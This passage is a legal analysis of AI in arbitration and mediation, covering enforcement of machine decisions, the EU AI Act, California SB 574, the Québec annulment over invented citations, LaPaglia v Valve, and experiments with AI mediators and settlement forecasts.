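Meliniotis found no English case on whether a court would enforce a machine's decision. He imagines a construction contract that refers disputes to a fully autonomous system. The system orders one side to pay, and that side refuses. The winner might ask the court to treat the output as an arbitral award, an adjudicator's decision, an expert determination, or simply something the parties promised to accept.

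The winner would gain most by calling the machine's output an award, because courts enforce awards readily. Meliniotis thinks this would fail. Section 33 of the Arbitration Act requires a tribunal to act fairly and adapt its procedure to the case, and he doubts that software can recognise when a party has had a fair chance to respond. He also relies on section 26 and a 2017 judgment that an adjudicator provides personal services that nobody else can perform. A court might then throw out the clause and hear the dispute itself, or keep the agreement to arbitrate and appoint a person under section 18. If the clause concerned statutory adjudication, the government's standard scheme would replace it.

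The objection about fairness is the weakest part of Meliniotis's argument. A system can extend a deadline when a party explains that its engineer is in hospital, and a tester can check whether it does so sensibly. Meliniotis says at the outset that his case does not depend on how well machines perform, yet this objection depends partly on things he thinks they cannot do. Section 26 supports him better, though its rule that an arbitrator's authority is personal mainly stops the arbitrator from passing the job to someone else. It less clearly limits what the parties may appoint in the first place.

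Expert determination is more promising than arbitration for a winner who wants to enforce a machine's decision. It rests on contract, and Meliniotis acknowledges that an expert's decision can survive a breach of natural justice that would undo an award. The expert need not be an individual, since parties often appoint a firm of accountants. Against this, Meliniotis cites a dictionary that defines an expert as a "person" with special knowledge or skill. He adds that people were responsible for the decision in every reported case, and that courts defer to experts because they trust professional judgement and accountability.

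Dictionary definitions carry little weight when the parties to a contract may define their own terms. The accountability argument is stronger, but the parties could partly meet it by appointing the company that runs the system. English law does not give experts the general immunity that arbitrators have, so a company that accepted the appointment might have to pay damages for a negligent answer. Meliniotis would object, correctly, that appointing a company adds no human judgement to the machine's decision. But the losing party could sue the company, whereas it has nobody to sue if the AI Arbitrator decides the case.

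On the last route, the winner would give the output no legal label and argue only that the parties promised to be bound by it. The court should hold them to that promise, as it does when a contract ties interest to the Bank of England's base rate or prices to an inflation index. Meliniotis considers this the strongest argument for enforcement. He answers it by distinguishing clauses that fix an input from clauses that fix an outcome. If a steel price index rises by 8%, the contract converts that figure into a payment, and the index provider hears no arguments and has no view on who is right. A system that reads both sides' submissions and declares a winner does a tribunal's work. The parties have then privately redesigned adjudication, and the court may refuse to enforce the output on grounds of public policy.

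The distinction works for the steel index but is less clear when the input is closer to what the parties dispute. The base rate is itself a judgement, because a committee of the Bank votes on it, and it counts as an input only because the committee is not judging these parties. A contract might let a system measure from site photographs how much drywall a crew installed, then multiply that quantity by an agreed price. The measurement looks like an input, but it decides who wins if the parties disagree only about the quantity. An English court would need a further test, perhaps whether the system must interpret the contract or choose between rival accounts.

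The wording of the contract could also answer Meliniotis's concern about supervision. He objects that a contract cannot make a court rubber-stamp an output that nobody can review. The parties could agree that a judge or human arbitrator may later reconsider the whole dispute, and that the machine's answer binds them only until then. His example includes such temporary decisions, but they carry much less risk of shutting out the courts. His remaining objection is that no person made the decision, and it would succeed only if a judge accepted it on its own merits.

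### A promise before the answer and a promise after it

Suppose two builders upload their files and the system proposes £45,000. Under Meliniotis's distinction, a court would enforce that sum if the builders read the proposal and then signed a settlement, because their agreement is the binding act. The court would not enforce it if they had promised beforehand to pay whatever the system decided, even if the output were identical.

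The settlement differs because people accepted this particular result. They could compare £45,000 with what they knew of the evidence and reject the figure if exhibit 31 was missing from the analysis. If a human arbitrator was already appointed, they could ask her to record the settlement as an agreed award under section 51 of the Arbitration Act, and the award would be easier to enforce abroad.

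Some contracts are hard to place on either side of this distinction. A contract might make the machine's answer binding unless one side objects within 14 days of receiving it. A builder who reads the answer and says nothing has arguably accepted it, but he agreed before he knew the result that his silence would count as acceptance. Such a clause also protects large firms better than small ones, because a large contractor's legal department will object in time whenever it loses, while a sole trader may miss the email. To preserve the purpose of Meliniotis's rule, a court could require a positive act of acceptance, such as a signature, after the answer arrives.

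### The EU's rules on high-risk systems

Public regulators place duties on those who build and use AI systems. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes some uses as high-risk, including systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to the facts, and systems "used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution" (Annex III, point 8(a)). Aceris Law's *Who Bears Responsibility for AI in Arbitration?* (2026) calls this the main way arbitration may fall under the high-risk rules. The Act can apply to companies outside the EU if people use their systems' output in the EU.

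Recital 61, in the Act's preamble, states that AI may support decision-making but must not replace it. Meliniotis takes the Act to be firmly opposed to full replacement. That overstates the Act's legal force, because a recital guides interpretation but imposes no duty of its own, and the Act's list of prohibited practices does not include AI arbitrators. Annex III is also a poor fit for autonomous arbitrators, because it covers systems that assist a decision-maker rather than act as one. A court would probably not exempt the most powerful systems on that reading, but the text was plainly written for assistive tools.

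Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome. The exemption covers narrow procedural or preparatory tasks and tools that improve work a person has already finished. On 19 May 2026 the European Commission published draft guidelines with examples, which Aceris Law summarises. Systems that analyse a case and draft the reasoning or the decision would be high-risk, even in small claims. Speech-to-text and evidence management would fall outside the category. Advanced search, language editing and a tool that suggests factual questions a draft does not address would be exempt.

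That last example is a sensible place to draw the line. An arbitrator who writes her own draft and has a system check it for overlooked exhibits is using a low-risk tool, but the full set of duties may apply if the system writes the draft and she checks it for omissions.

Aceris Law considers it unclear whether the AI Arbitrator is covered, given the human arbitrator's role. However, its functions closely match the Commission's examples. The exemption would be hard to claim because the AAA would have to maintain that a complete draft award, with reasons and a sum, does not materially influence the award that the arbitrator signs. That would make the savings hard to explain.

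Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, govern their training data, keep technical records and logs, and design for human oversight. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. This demands more than a reviewer's signature, and statutes rarely mention automation bias by name. But the article concerns what reviewers are able to do, so a provider could satisfy it with good training and a prominent "reject" button even if arbitrators hardly ever pressed it. Meliniotis similarly criticises the Act for treating a human in the loop as the solution when that person may gradually stop doing the thinking.

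Sixteen arbitral institutions objected to the Commission's draft guidelines in a joint letter of 23 July 2026. The draft lists commercial arbitration institutions among the bodies whose use of AI would be covered. According to Aceris Law, the institutions argued that the duties would fall on the wrong actor, because they administer cases and do not decide them. They asked for the same exclusion the draft gives to bodies that administer courts.

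This is a fair point for most of the signatories. The ICC does not write its tribunals' awards, and it would be odd to hold it responsible for software that an arbitrator bought herself. But the AAA and its international division also signed, and the AAA builds and trains a system that drafts decisions on the merits. The AAA may well be that system's provider under the Act, whether or not it is also the body that decides. Aceris Law points out that institutions also make some contestable decisions themselves. If the ICC's Court used AI to search its past rulings and apply them to a challenge against an arbitrator, that would look much less like administration.

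None of this binds anyone yet. The Commission had not issued final guidelines as of 23 August 2026, according to Aceris Law, and the EU has postponed the duties for systems listed in Annex III to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported in July. The Act also does not provide that a breach invalidates an award. A losing party might argue that an award made in breach of the Act violates public policy, because the EU's Court of Justice held in *Eco Swiss* (1999) that national courts must treat a breach of EU competition law as a violation of public policy. It is unsettled whether the same applies to the AI Act.

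### India's draft and California's statute

India's Supreme Court published 57 draft regulations on AI in courts on 3 June 2026. They would require AI to remain "strictly subservient to human judgment" and hold a human decision-maker solely accountable. On 2 July the court applied the same idea in a judgment that criticised two company-law tribunals for relying on invented material as precedent. *Beyond the Courtroom*, a Kluwer Arbitration Blog post by the lawyers Pavitra Singh and Sambhav Sharma, still described the regulations as a draft in mid-September.

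The Indian draft governs courts, not arbitrators. Singh and Sharma advise against copying it wholesale, because a judge and a court registry belong to one public institution, while in arbitration the lawyers, the tribunal and the institution use AI separately and owe different duties. The sixteen institutions made a similar complaint about the EU. Kluwer Arbitration Blog nevertheless credits the draft with raising the question of where assistance ends and adjudication begins, which arbitration's own guidelines have answered only in general terms.

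California went further on 30 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 574 into law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Mayer Brown's *California Becomes First US State To Legislate Limits On AI Use* (2026) describes it as the first state statute aimed specifically at lawyers' and arbitrators' use of generative AI. Under the enacted text, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026), an arbitrator may not delegate "any part of their decisionmaking process" to a generative AI tool. An arbitrator may rely on AI-generated information from outside the record only after telling the parties and, as far as practical, letting them comment.

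The legislature considered a much stricter version. *SB 574* (2026), a July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, shows that the bill then also barred arbitrators from delegating any task to AI if this could influence a procedural or substantive decision. That wording closely follows Ciarb's guideline. The bill would also have made arbitrators responsible for every aspect of the award. The AAA opposed the bill unless amended, warning against safeguards that impede responsible innovation. The legislature removed both provisions before the bill became law.

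The words deleted from the bill's longer list will matter in the first lawsuit. An arbitrator who had a machine summarise the evidence can argue that the legislature considered banning uses that merely influence a decision and dropped the idea. Her opponent can cite the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which thought the longer list mostly contained synonyms for "delegate", and argue that deleting synonyms changes nothing. WilmerHale's *California Adopts Law To Impose New Guardrails On Attorneys And Arbitrators* (2026) lists the boundary between permitted help and forbidden delegation as one of the law's unresolved questions.

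The AI Arbitrator is the obvious test case. Reed Smith's *California Senate Bill 574 proposes AI regulations for attorneys, arbitrators* (2026) concluded from an early draft that arbitrations based in California could not use the tool, and Daily Journal's *AI in ADR* expected the bill to make it "virtually unusable". The central sentence of those drafts survived in the final law. Mayer Brown, discussing the final version, is more cautious and asks whether party consent, a narrow class of cases and human review will satisfy legislatures and courts that insist on a human decision. The statute has no exception for parties who consent. The AAA can respond that its human arbitrator delegates nothing, because she makes the decision when she approves or rewrites the draft. That argument would be stronger with evidence of how often she rewrites drafts.

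The ban also has two gaps. It applies only to generative AI, so it would not cover a program that applied a fixed formula, like the English one for instalments. It also forbids only delegation by an arbitrator, so it would not cover two companies that appointed a system as their sole arbitrator, since no human arbitrator would have delegated anything. The companies would probably still fail in a California court, but under the state's older arbitration law, which places the duty to disclose conflicts on a "person" who serves as a neutral arbitrator.

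The new section sets no penalty. In practice, parties will enforce it by challenging awards, and Mayer Brown expects that signs of undisclosed AI use or improper delegation may now support a challenge. The losing party would still have to find those signs, and it can seldom tell from a finished award who wrote the first draft.

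## What courts do when an arbitrator has relied on AI

Long before AI could do any of an arbitrator's work, losing parties complained that arbitrators had delegated it to someone else, usually the tribunal secretary. Courts had to decide how much help an arbitrator may accept, and those cases are the closest precedents for an arbitrator who relies on AI.

### Secretaries who drafted and advised

In March 2016 the chairman of a three-member London tribunal meant to forward a message from one party's lawyers to the tribunal's secretary and ask for a reaction. He sent it to a paralegal at the lawyers' own firm instead. The firm's client then examined how long each person had spent on three procedural decisions. On the decision refusing to pause the case, the secretary had spent 14 hours, the chairman 10, and the two co-arbitrators 4¾ and 2. The LCIA removed the chairman over comments he had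 made at a conference, but it rejected the complaint about the secretary. The client also asked the High Court to remove the co-arbitrators, arguing that they had let the secretary do their job.

In *P v Q & Ors*, Mr Justice Popplewell (2017) refused to remove the arbitrators. Ashurst's *Tribunal Secretaries* (2017) reports that he accepted that a properly supervised secretary may research the law and draft parts of an award. He also accepted that an arbitrator can hear the secretary's views and still exercise independent judgement. According to Gowling WLG's *Application to remove arbitrators dismissed*, he compared the secretary to a judge's law clerk. The co-arbitrators had told the LCIA that they read the papers and formed a preliminary view before they received the chairman's drafts. Working in that order also protects a reviewer from anchoring on a machine's draft, though the evidence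 that the co-arbitrators did so was their own word.

The client also argued that if the chairman had secretly delegated his thinking, the co-arbitrators' decisions were tainted even if they had behaved properly. The argument failed with the rest of the application, but the same problem will arise with AI, because a chairman can circulate a machine's draft as his own and his colleagues may have no way of knowing.

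Russia made a similar complaint in a much larger case in the Netherlands. In 2014 a tribunal in The Hague ordered it to pay more than $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos. Russia argued, among other things, that the tribunal's assistant had written much of the awards, citing the hours he worked and a linguist's analysis of the style. A district court annulled the awards in 2016 because it found that the tribunal had lacked jurisdiction, so it did not need to decide who wrote them. The Hague Court of Appeal reinstated them in 2020 and rejected the complaint about the assistant. It accepted that an assistant may draft parts of an award if the arbitrators make the decisions and adopt the text as their own.

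In both countries, an arbitrator may use a helper's wording and even opinions. She delegates improperly only if she stops judging the case herself. This test is lenient, and a party can seldom show that an arbitrator has failed it.

### The award in Québec

The Superior Court of Québec annulled an arbitral award on 22 April 2026. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* describes the case as the first of its kind to be publicly reported. Centre de Santé Osman, which provides housing for adults in care, signed two agreements in August 2019 to provide places for a Montréal health authority, now part of Santé Québec. The first resident arrived in July 2022. Osman sought about C$1.2 million for the time before that, because it had declared places available.

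The authority refused to pay in August 2021 and confirmed its refusal that November. A national agreement gave Osman 90 days to send a written notice of disagreement. ARIHQ, the association that represents such residences, sent one on 1 August 2024, nearly three years later. Michel Jeanniot, the sole arbitrator, heard half a day of argument in July 2025 and on 8 August dismissed the claim as late.

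ARIHQ and Osman had argued before Jeanniot that Québec's Civil Code forbids contracts from changing the legal limitation period, which was three years. He answered that a clear, negotiated deadline was valid and cited an article and four decisions in support, none of which existed. Nobody could find the article, which he attributed to Frédéric Bachand. The reference numbers he gave for three court decisions led to unrelated cases. The legal publisher SOQUIJ confirmed that the fourth decision, an arbitral award said to uphold a 30-day contractual deadline, did not exist. A real decision with a similar number concerned a 30-day limit in the labour code, so it would not have supported him.

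Under article 648 of the Code of Civil Procedure, Justice Sheehan (2026) could annul the award in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* only on a ground listed in article 646. ARIHQ and Osman first relied on public policy, but that argument failed because even a mistake about a mandatory rule of law is not a ground for annulment.

Their other ground was that the arbitrator had not followed the agreed procedure. Santé Québec pointed out that the code does not list AI use as a reason to annul. Sheehan agreed but thought this did not settle the matter. He reasoned that parties who choose an arbitrator may expect that person to decide, and that writing the reasons is part of testing the decision. Article 644 also requires arbitrators to keep their deliberations secret, so that the award reflects only their own opinions. He concluded that an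 arbitrator may use researchers, clerks and translators but may not hand over the decision or the writing of the reasons.

Santé Québec also argued that without an expert the court should not find that Jeanniot had used AI. Sheehan replied that the ordinary civil standard applied, so the finding needed only to be more likely than not. Because every authority supporting the arbitrator's own reasoning was invented, Sheehan inferred that Jeanniot had delegated his authority and abdicated his role of reviewing the result. Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux (2026), in *When AI Hallucinates the Law*, attribute to the court the milder phrase that Jeanniot "delegated part of his decision-making power", but those words come from the applicants' argument.

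Sheehan added that an award does not fail merely because it contains wrong references or because the arbitrator used AI to draft it. A court must weigh the nature of the breach and its effect on the integrity of the procedure and on the award. Minimal use of AI, or use on a less important issue, could lead to a different result. Here the invented decisions were central, and a party could reasonably think that checking them would have made the arbitrator reconsider. Sheehan annulled the award and gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator.

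Sheehan's finding that the breach probably affected the result is his most debatable step. Earlier in the judgment, he cited a real 2012 decision in which Québec's Court of Appeal upheld a contractual 120-day notice requirement against the same objection. Jeanniot could have relied on it and reached the same outcome. But Jeanniot had treated the deadline as a kind of forfeiture clause, which Sheehan thought only legislation can create, and an arbitrator in another dispute had answered the same question differently. A new arbitrator could decide either way, so ARIHQ and Osman may lose again, though on better reasoning.

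### Delegation or invented authorities

Mayer Brown reports that Jeanniot told Global Arbitration Review, a trade publication, that he drafted the award himself, then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities and did not check them. If that is true, he decided the case himself and the tool added false support afterwards. Under the test for secretaries, that looks like carelessness rather than delegation.

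Lawyers who have written about the judgment disagree about what was wrong with the award. Taylor Wessing (2026) says the arbitrator impermissibly used AI in drafting it. Ziegler and Cyr (2026), in *Québec Superior Court annuls arbitral award due to fictitious authorities*, describe an improper delegation of decision-making authority. Arbitration Matters' *Arbitrator's use of AI in award undermined arbitral process, justified annulment* focuses on the invented authorities and the procedure the parties had chosen. Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration* calls the problem a breach of procedural fairness, although the applicants had withdrawn their claim that the arbitrator denied them a hearing. Blake (2026) draws the broadest lesson in *Don't use artificial intelligence in reasons for decision*, a title that is hard to reconcile with the room Sheehan left for minor use.

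The disagreement over the court's ground affects future awards. If the ground was delegation, an award is at risk whenever a machine decided the case, even if every citation is correct. If it was the invented authorities, an award is safe once someone has checked the citations. Sheehan expressly found delegation, which supports the first reading, but he inferred it only from the false citations, which supports the second. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* concludes that AI drafting alone would not have invalidated the award if the arbitrator had verified his authorities.

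The blog also notes that the Québec provision closely mirrors Article V(1)(d) of the New York Convention and the matching rule in the Model Law, so the judgment may guide courts elsewhere. Most of those courts require a serious defect or some effect on the outcome. In England, according to Mayer Brown, a party would have to show that the tribunal might well have reached a different conclusion without the irregularity. An English judge who thought the 90-day limit plainly binding could therefore have left a similar award in place, even though it cited invented cases.

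### LaPaglia's complaint against Valve

John LaPaglia buys computer games on Steam, Valve's online store. He claimed that Valve had broken competition law, causing him to overpay by about $3,267. Michael Saydah, an AAA arbitrator, heard his claim with those of 22 other customers over ten days in December 2024. Saydah received the last brief on 23 December and issued a 29-page award in Valve's favour on 7 January 2025.

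LaPaglia's lawyer, Morrow (2025), in *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award*, asked a federal court in California to vacate it. Besides two complaints about procedure, she alleged that Saydah had exceeded his powers by outsourcing his role to AI. She relied on four signs:

- Saydah had finished quickly, over Christmas, and was due to leave for the Galápagos on the day the award came out.
- During a break in the hearing he had mentioned using ChatGPT to write a short article about an aviation club.
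- The award contained facts that were not in the record, such as a claim that Roblox, a children's game, had succeeded with horror elements.
- ChatGPT, when a law clerk showed it the Roblox passage, answered that AI had probably written it.

The speed proves little, since 29 pages in 15 days is only about two pages a day. Valve replied that the arbitrator might have used a template or worked through the holidays (Esports Legal News, 2025). ChatGPT's opinion of a paragraph's style is even weaker evidence. The facts from outside the record are the strongest of the four pieces of evidence because language models produce such details, but people who half-remember a news story do too. If a tribunal relies on material that neither side has seen, the losing party can object no matter who wrote the passage, and that objection may serve it better than an argument about authorship.

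In *LaPaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025), Judge Ruth Bermudez Montenegro of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California dismissed the petition for lack of jurisdiction on 9 December 2025, without ruling on the claim that the arbitrator had relied on AI. The Federal Arbitration Act does not by itself give federal courts power to hear such a petition, which must raise a question of federal law or put more than $75,000 at stake between citizens of different states. Under the Supreme Court's 2022 decision in *Badgerow v. Walters*, the judge could look only at the petition and not at the underlying dispute, so LaPaglia's federal competition claims did not count. The award was zero, which did not meet the $75,000 threshold. Valve told the judge that a state court in Washington had confirmed the award in June.

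Before the dismissal, Reynolds wrote in *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award* that no American court had ruled on whether AI authorship alone justifies vacating an award. The dismissal left that question open, but it suggests that state courts are likely to answer it. The AAA's AI Arbitrator handles small claims, so a domestic party that loses there would normally meet the same barrier in federal court. State judges will probably hear most challenges to the small awards that supporters of delegation most want to use machines for.

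### What a finished award reveals

The law forbids an arbitrator to let a machine decide, but the two cases show that a losing party cannot see whether this happened. The party sees only the award, and can check whether its authorities exist and whether its facts are in the record.

| | The authorities are real | The authorities are invented |
|---|---|---|
| The arbitrator decided | The award stands | A court may annul it, as in Jeanniot's account |
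| The machine decided and the arbitrator signed unread | The award will probably stand, because nobody can tell | A court may annul it |

An award is more likely to be annulled if the arbitrator thinks hard about the case but pads the reasons carelessly than if the arbitrator signs a competent AI draft without reading it. Annulment is therefore a better safeguard against error than against delegation. It will protect even less against delegation as AI systems invent fewer authorities, or as arbitrators run every draft through a program that checks citations. Such a check would have saved Jeanniot's award without adding any judgement to it.

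Software meant to detect machine-written text cannot reliably show whether an arbitrator let AI decide a case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI drafted 100 of 1,000 awards, and that a detector flags 90% of those but also 10% of the awards people wrote. It would flag 90 awards of each kind, so half the flagged awards would be by people. Even a perfect detector would only show whether AI wrote the text, not whether it made the decision. It would flag a ruling by a judge such as Rodriguez, who decides first and then has AI write it up, but miss an award in which an arbitrator had rewritten AI's conclusions in her own style.

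Time records are weaker evidence of an arbitrator's reliance on AI than of reliance on a secretary. The party in *P v Q* could compare the secretary's 14 hours with a co-arbitrator's two, but AI takes minutes and leaves no time record. The arbitrator's own hours are still useful, because somebody who billed 40 minutes for a 2,000-page transcript has not read it. However, an arbitrator on a flat fee may not record any hours.

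### Disclosure and the secrecy of deliberations

Some rules already require arbitrators to tell the parties about certain uses of AI. Disclosure takes little effort and lets the parties object before anyone knows who will win. It also protects the arbitrator. In England, as Mayer Brown explains, a party that takes part without objecting loses the right to challenge the award on grounds it could have discovered with reasonable diligence. But an arbitrator who has stopped reading the files is the least likely to disclose it, and a truthful statement that she used a tool to "assist with drafting" could mean anything from correcting punctuation to deciding the case.

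A court could question the arbitrator afterwards. In *P v Q*, the arbitrators answered the allegations in letters to the LCIA, and much of their defence relied on those answers. An arbitrator accused of relying on AI could say which tools she used, whether she had reached a conclusion before seeing their output, and whether she read the main exhibits. The court would learn nothing about her reasons from her answers, which would also be hard to test even if she sincerely believed them.

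Logs of the arbitrator's AI use would be better evidence. Mayer Brown advises arbitrators to keep a clear record of how they used AI, partly for their own protection. But such a record may contain the arbitrator's deliberations. For example, if the arbitrator in the drywall case typed "I don't believe the site manager, but does it matter?", the general contractor would want to read it.

English law offers the contractor little hope of disclosure. In a separate ruling in *P v Q*, Popplewell refused to order the arbitrators to disclose documents about the secretary's work. Linklaters' *English High Court rejects attempt to obtain disclosure from arbitrators* explains that the material arbitrators use in deciding is immune from disclosure, as a judge's is. A court would order disclosure only "in the very rarest of cases, if ever", as quoted in Bird & Bird's *English court rules on the role of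 tribunal secretaries*. If messages to a secretary have that protection, there is a good argument that prompts to a machine should have it too.

There are sound reasons to keep deliberations secret. Arbitrators who expect the loser to read their doubts will stop writing them down, and every award would invite a second dispute about how the first was decided. Sheehan used this secrecy as an argument against delegation to AI, but it also hides such delegation from the parties it is meant to protect. He also warned that a decision-maker who enters confidential material into an AI tool may breach the duty of secrecy, because the tool may retain the material and reveal it to other users. An arbitrator would struggle to argue convincingly that her conversation with an AI tool should be kept secret when she had already shared it with a software company.

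Much of the conflict disappears if records of what an arbitrator did are kept separate from records of what she thought. Suppose a log shows that she opened the exhibits for six minutes in total, received the draft award, and signed it unchanged nine minutes later. The log would not disclose her opinions, but it would be much stronger evidence than anything LaPaglia had. She should have the chance to explain it, since she might have read the file on paper, for example. A court could order disclosure of these times and edit counts without requiring her prompts or drafts. If these raised concerns, an independent person could read the prompts and drafts in confidence and report only whether she had formed her own view. The LCIA did something similar in *P v Q* when it appointed three experienced arbitrators to hear the challenge. The AAA would be a poor choice of reviewer for its own AI Arbitrator,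 because it built the system.

Even a party that proved delegation might not win. Sheehan's test and the English one both consider the effect on the result, and a court may think the arbitrator would have reached the same outcome herself. On Meliniotis's view, the parties are still injured, because the person they appointed didn't decide their case. *P v Q* involved a milder version of this problem. After the LCIA replaced the chairman, the new tribunal reviewed all three disputed decisions without the secretary and confirmed them. A fresh decision by a person costs more than a finding that the error made no difference, but it gives the losing party the human decision it contracted for.

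Someone also has to decide when a log may be opened. Letting every losing party demand it would add an expensive second stage to a $2,500 procedure. But if the losing party first had to show that the award relied on an invented case or a fact with no source, a competent AI draft that the arbitrator never read would go undetected. An institution could cover that gap by having an outsider inspect the logs of a random sample of awards, including unchallenged ones.

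## What human control means in mediation

A mediator cannot impose a settlement, so she has no such decision to delegate to a machine. Even if she lets a machine write every message she sends, the parties can still refuse to settle. Human control in mediation therefore depends on whether the parties settle freely and understand what they are signing.

American mediators call this self-determination. AAA/ABA/ACR's *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005) define it as a "voluntary, uncoerced decision" in which each party makes free and informed choices about the process and the outcome. It includes choosing the mediator and withdrawing from the mediation. According to the standards, a mediator cannot personally ensure that every choice is informed, so she should, where appropriate, tell parties about the importance of consulting other professionals.

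A party can be influenced and still exercise self-determination. A subcontractor who learns that her claim is weak, for example, ought to lower her demand. But suppose the mediator's software displays a $30,000 settlement figure on a shared screen and both sides sign five minutes later. Although either side could have refused, the software has come close to deciding the case if neither can explain the figure and both assume an arbitrator would have reached it too. A court would still enforce the settlement, so before anyone signs, the mediator should ask each side privately why the figure is acceptable and what would happen if they said no.

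### What AI can do in a mediation

| Role | Example in the drywall case | Main risk to the parties' choice |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising positions | Condenses each side's account before the session | Nobody discusses exhibit 31 because the summary left it out |
| Drafting messages | Rewords an angry email | The other side never learns how angry the sender is |
| Suggesting terms | Proposes $30,000 in two instalments | The parties haggle over that proposal and stop looking for others |
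| Predicting the outcome | Forecasts an award of $45,000 | The parties treat the forecast as a ruling |
| Conducting the mediation | Decides when to speak and whom to press | Nobody notices that one side is confused or afraid |
| Negotiating for a party | Makes and accepts offers | The agent commits the party to terms it has not read |

One program can take several of these roles. *LLMediator* (2023), an early prototype built on GPT-4, could reword inflammatory messages, draft interventions for a human mediator and potentially intervene by itself. Even rewording can remove important information. Slaw's *AI in Mediation* (2026) notes that some of the most important information in a mediation is in tone, hesitation, anger and what the lawyers leave unsaid. A tool that changes "you lied to my crew" to "we remember this differently" may calm the contractor, but it also hides what the subcontractor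 most wants him to admit.

### How a forecast moves the bargaining range

One party can get a non-binding forecast from the Resolution Simulator by uploading both sides' arguments and evidence, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Resolution Simulator* page. The page lists August as the launch date and describes the tool as covering commercial and construction disputes that can be decided on documents alone.

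Suppose the subcontractor expects an arbitrator to award her $40,000, the contractor expects to pay $20,000, and arbitration would cost each of them $8,000. If they care only about money, she will settle for no less than $32,000 and he will pay no more than $28,000, so they cannot agree. Now suppose the system forecasts the award, and anyone who sees the forecast moves their own estimate halfway towards it. The system forecasts $45,000 with exhibit 31 in the file and nothing without it.

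| Who sees which forecast | Least she will take | Most he will pay | Room to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $32,000 | $28,000 | None |
| Both see $45,000 | $34,500 | $40,500 | $6,000 |
| Both see $0 | $12,000 | $18,000 | $6,000 |
| Only he sees $45,000 | $32,000 | $40,500 | $8,500 |
| Only he sees $0 | $32,000 | $18,000 | None |

The forecast that missed the key email creates as much room to settle as the one that found it. The parties could not agree before because their estimates were too far apart, and any shared figure brings them closer. If each gives the forecast a weight of *w*, their estimates will be (1 − *w*) × $20,000 apart. They can settle once that gap is no more than their combined costs of $16,000, which happens when *w* reaches 20%, whatever the forecast figure is. The forecast's accuracy determines who gains, and here missing the email costs the subcontractor about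 $22,500. A mediator who counted only settlements would still rate both forecasts a success.

If the contractor uses the tool privately, a good forecast may warn him that he is exposed, while one based on a thin file may make him more stubborn. The risk is greater when he shows the result to the subcontractor, because he chose the materials behind it. He could leave out exhibit 31, or run ten versions of the file and print the most favourable result. The American Arbitration Association's *Resolution Simulator Powered by the AI Arbitrator* (2026), a one-page overview, calls the system "Neutral by Design" because it weighs the materials for both sides evenly, but that does not correct for how the contractor selected them. A forecast that one side brings to a mediation is part of that side's argument, and the other side should be able to see everything that went into it.

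Wolters Kluwer's *The Neutral in the Machine?* contrasts the simulator with SCC Express, a service that assesses a dispute after both parties agree to refer it. An AI forecast could work the same way if both sides uploaded their own evidence and received the result together. They would probably also trust the forecast more, so its errors would do more harm.

Parties give a forecast even more weight if the mediator presents it. NYSBA's *Lawyer-Mediators and ABA Opinion 518* explains that American lawyers may exaggerate a little when they bargain for a client, but not when they act as mediators, because parties rely more on what a neutral tells them. If a mediator passes on a machine's figure without being able to defend it, the parties trust the figure because they trust the mediator.

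### Experiments with AI mediators

Early experiments tested the quality of an AI mediator's words. For *Robots in the Middle* (2024), Tan, Westermann and colleagues invented 50 short disputes and had both GPT-4o and human annotators choose a type of intervention and write a message. Evaluators who did not know which was which rated the model's choice as equal or better in 62% of disputes and its message in 84%. For the choice of intervention, they preferred the model's in 22 disputes and the human's in 19, with nine ties. The annotators were the researchers, none of whom had experience as a mediator, and some of them assigned blame, which mediators normally avoid. No real disputant read the messages, so the study could not test whether they would have helped.

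Tessler and colleagues' Habermas Machine, also from 2024, looks for common ground among people who disagree about social or political issues. According to Bergen and Kraus's *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026), a language model drafts several group statements, and another model ranks them by predicting which ones each member would prefer. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) cites the system as evidence that people may find a consensus written with AI clearer and less biased. But signing a settlement, unlike endorsing a statement, may cost someone $30,000. A mediator that ranked settlement terms this way would find the ones people were most likely to accept, which need not be the ones that served them best.

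In the newest trial, reported in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), 164 people each played an online seller in a live dispute with a customer who claimed to have received the wrong basketball jersey. GPT-4o played the customer, and the two sides argued over a refund, two hostile reviews and an apology. The researchers assigned each seller to an AI mediator based on GPT-5, a human mediator recruited online, or no mediator.

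| | AI mediator | Human novice | No mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 55 | 50 | 59 |
| Ended without agreement | 47.3% | 58.0% | 54.2% |
| Chances to intervene that the mediator used to suggest a trade-off | 38% | 7% | n/a |

The differences in agreement rates could easily be chance. The researchers would have needed roughly 800 disputes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap as small as the one between the AI mediator and no mediator. Sellers' messages expressed less anger, fear and sadness after the AI intervened, with the average score falling from 0.24 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the human mediators produced no significant drop. However, another language model scored the emotions, and its scores matched people's moderately well for anger but hardly at all for fear or sadness.

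The AI's suggestions were also specific. In one dispute, it offered a choice between a partial refund with revised reviews and a full refund on return of the jersey. Such proposals help people who are stuck but may lead them to overlook a third option. Both the human and AI mediators could see each side's stated priorities, which real parties often conceal. The human mediators, who were novices, earned a bonus only if the parties agreed, although under the Model Standards mediators should not accept a fee that depends on the result.

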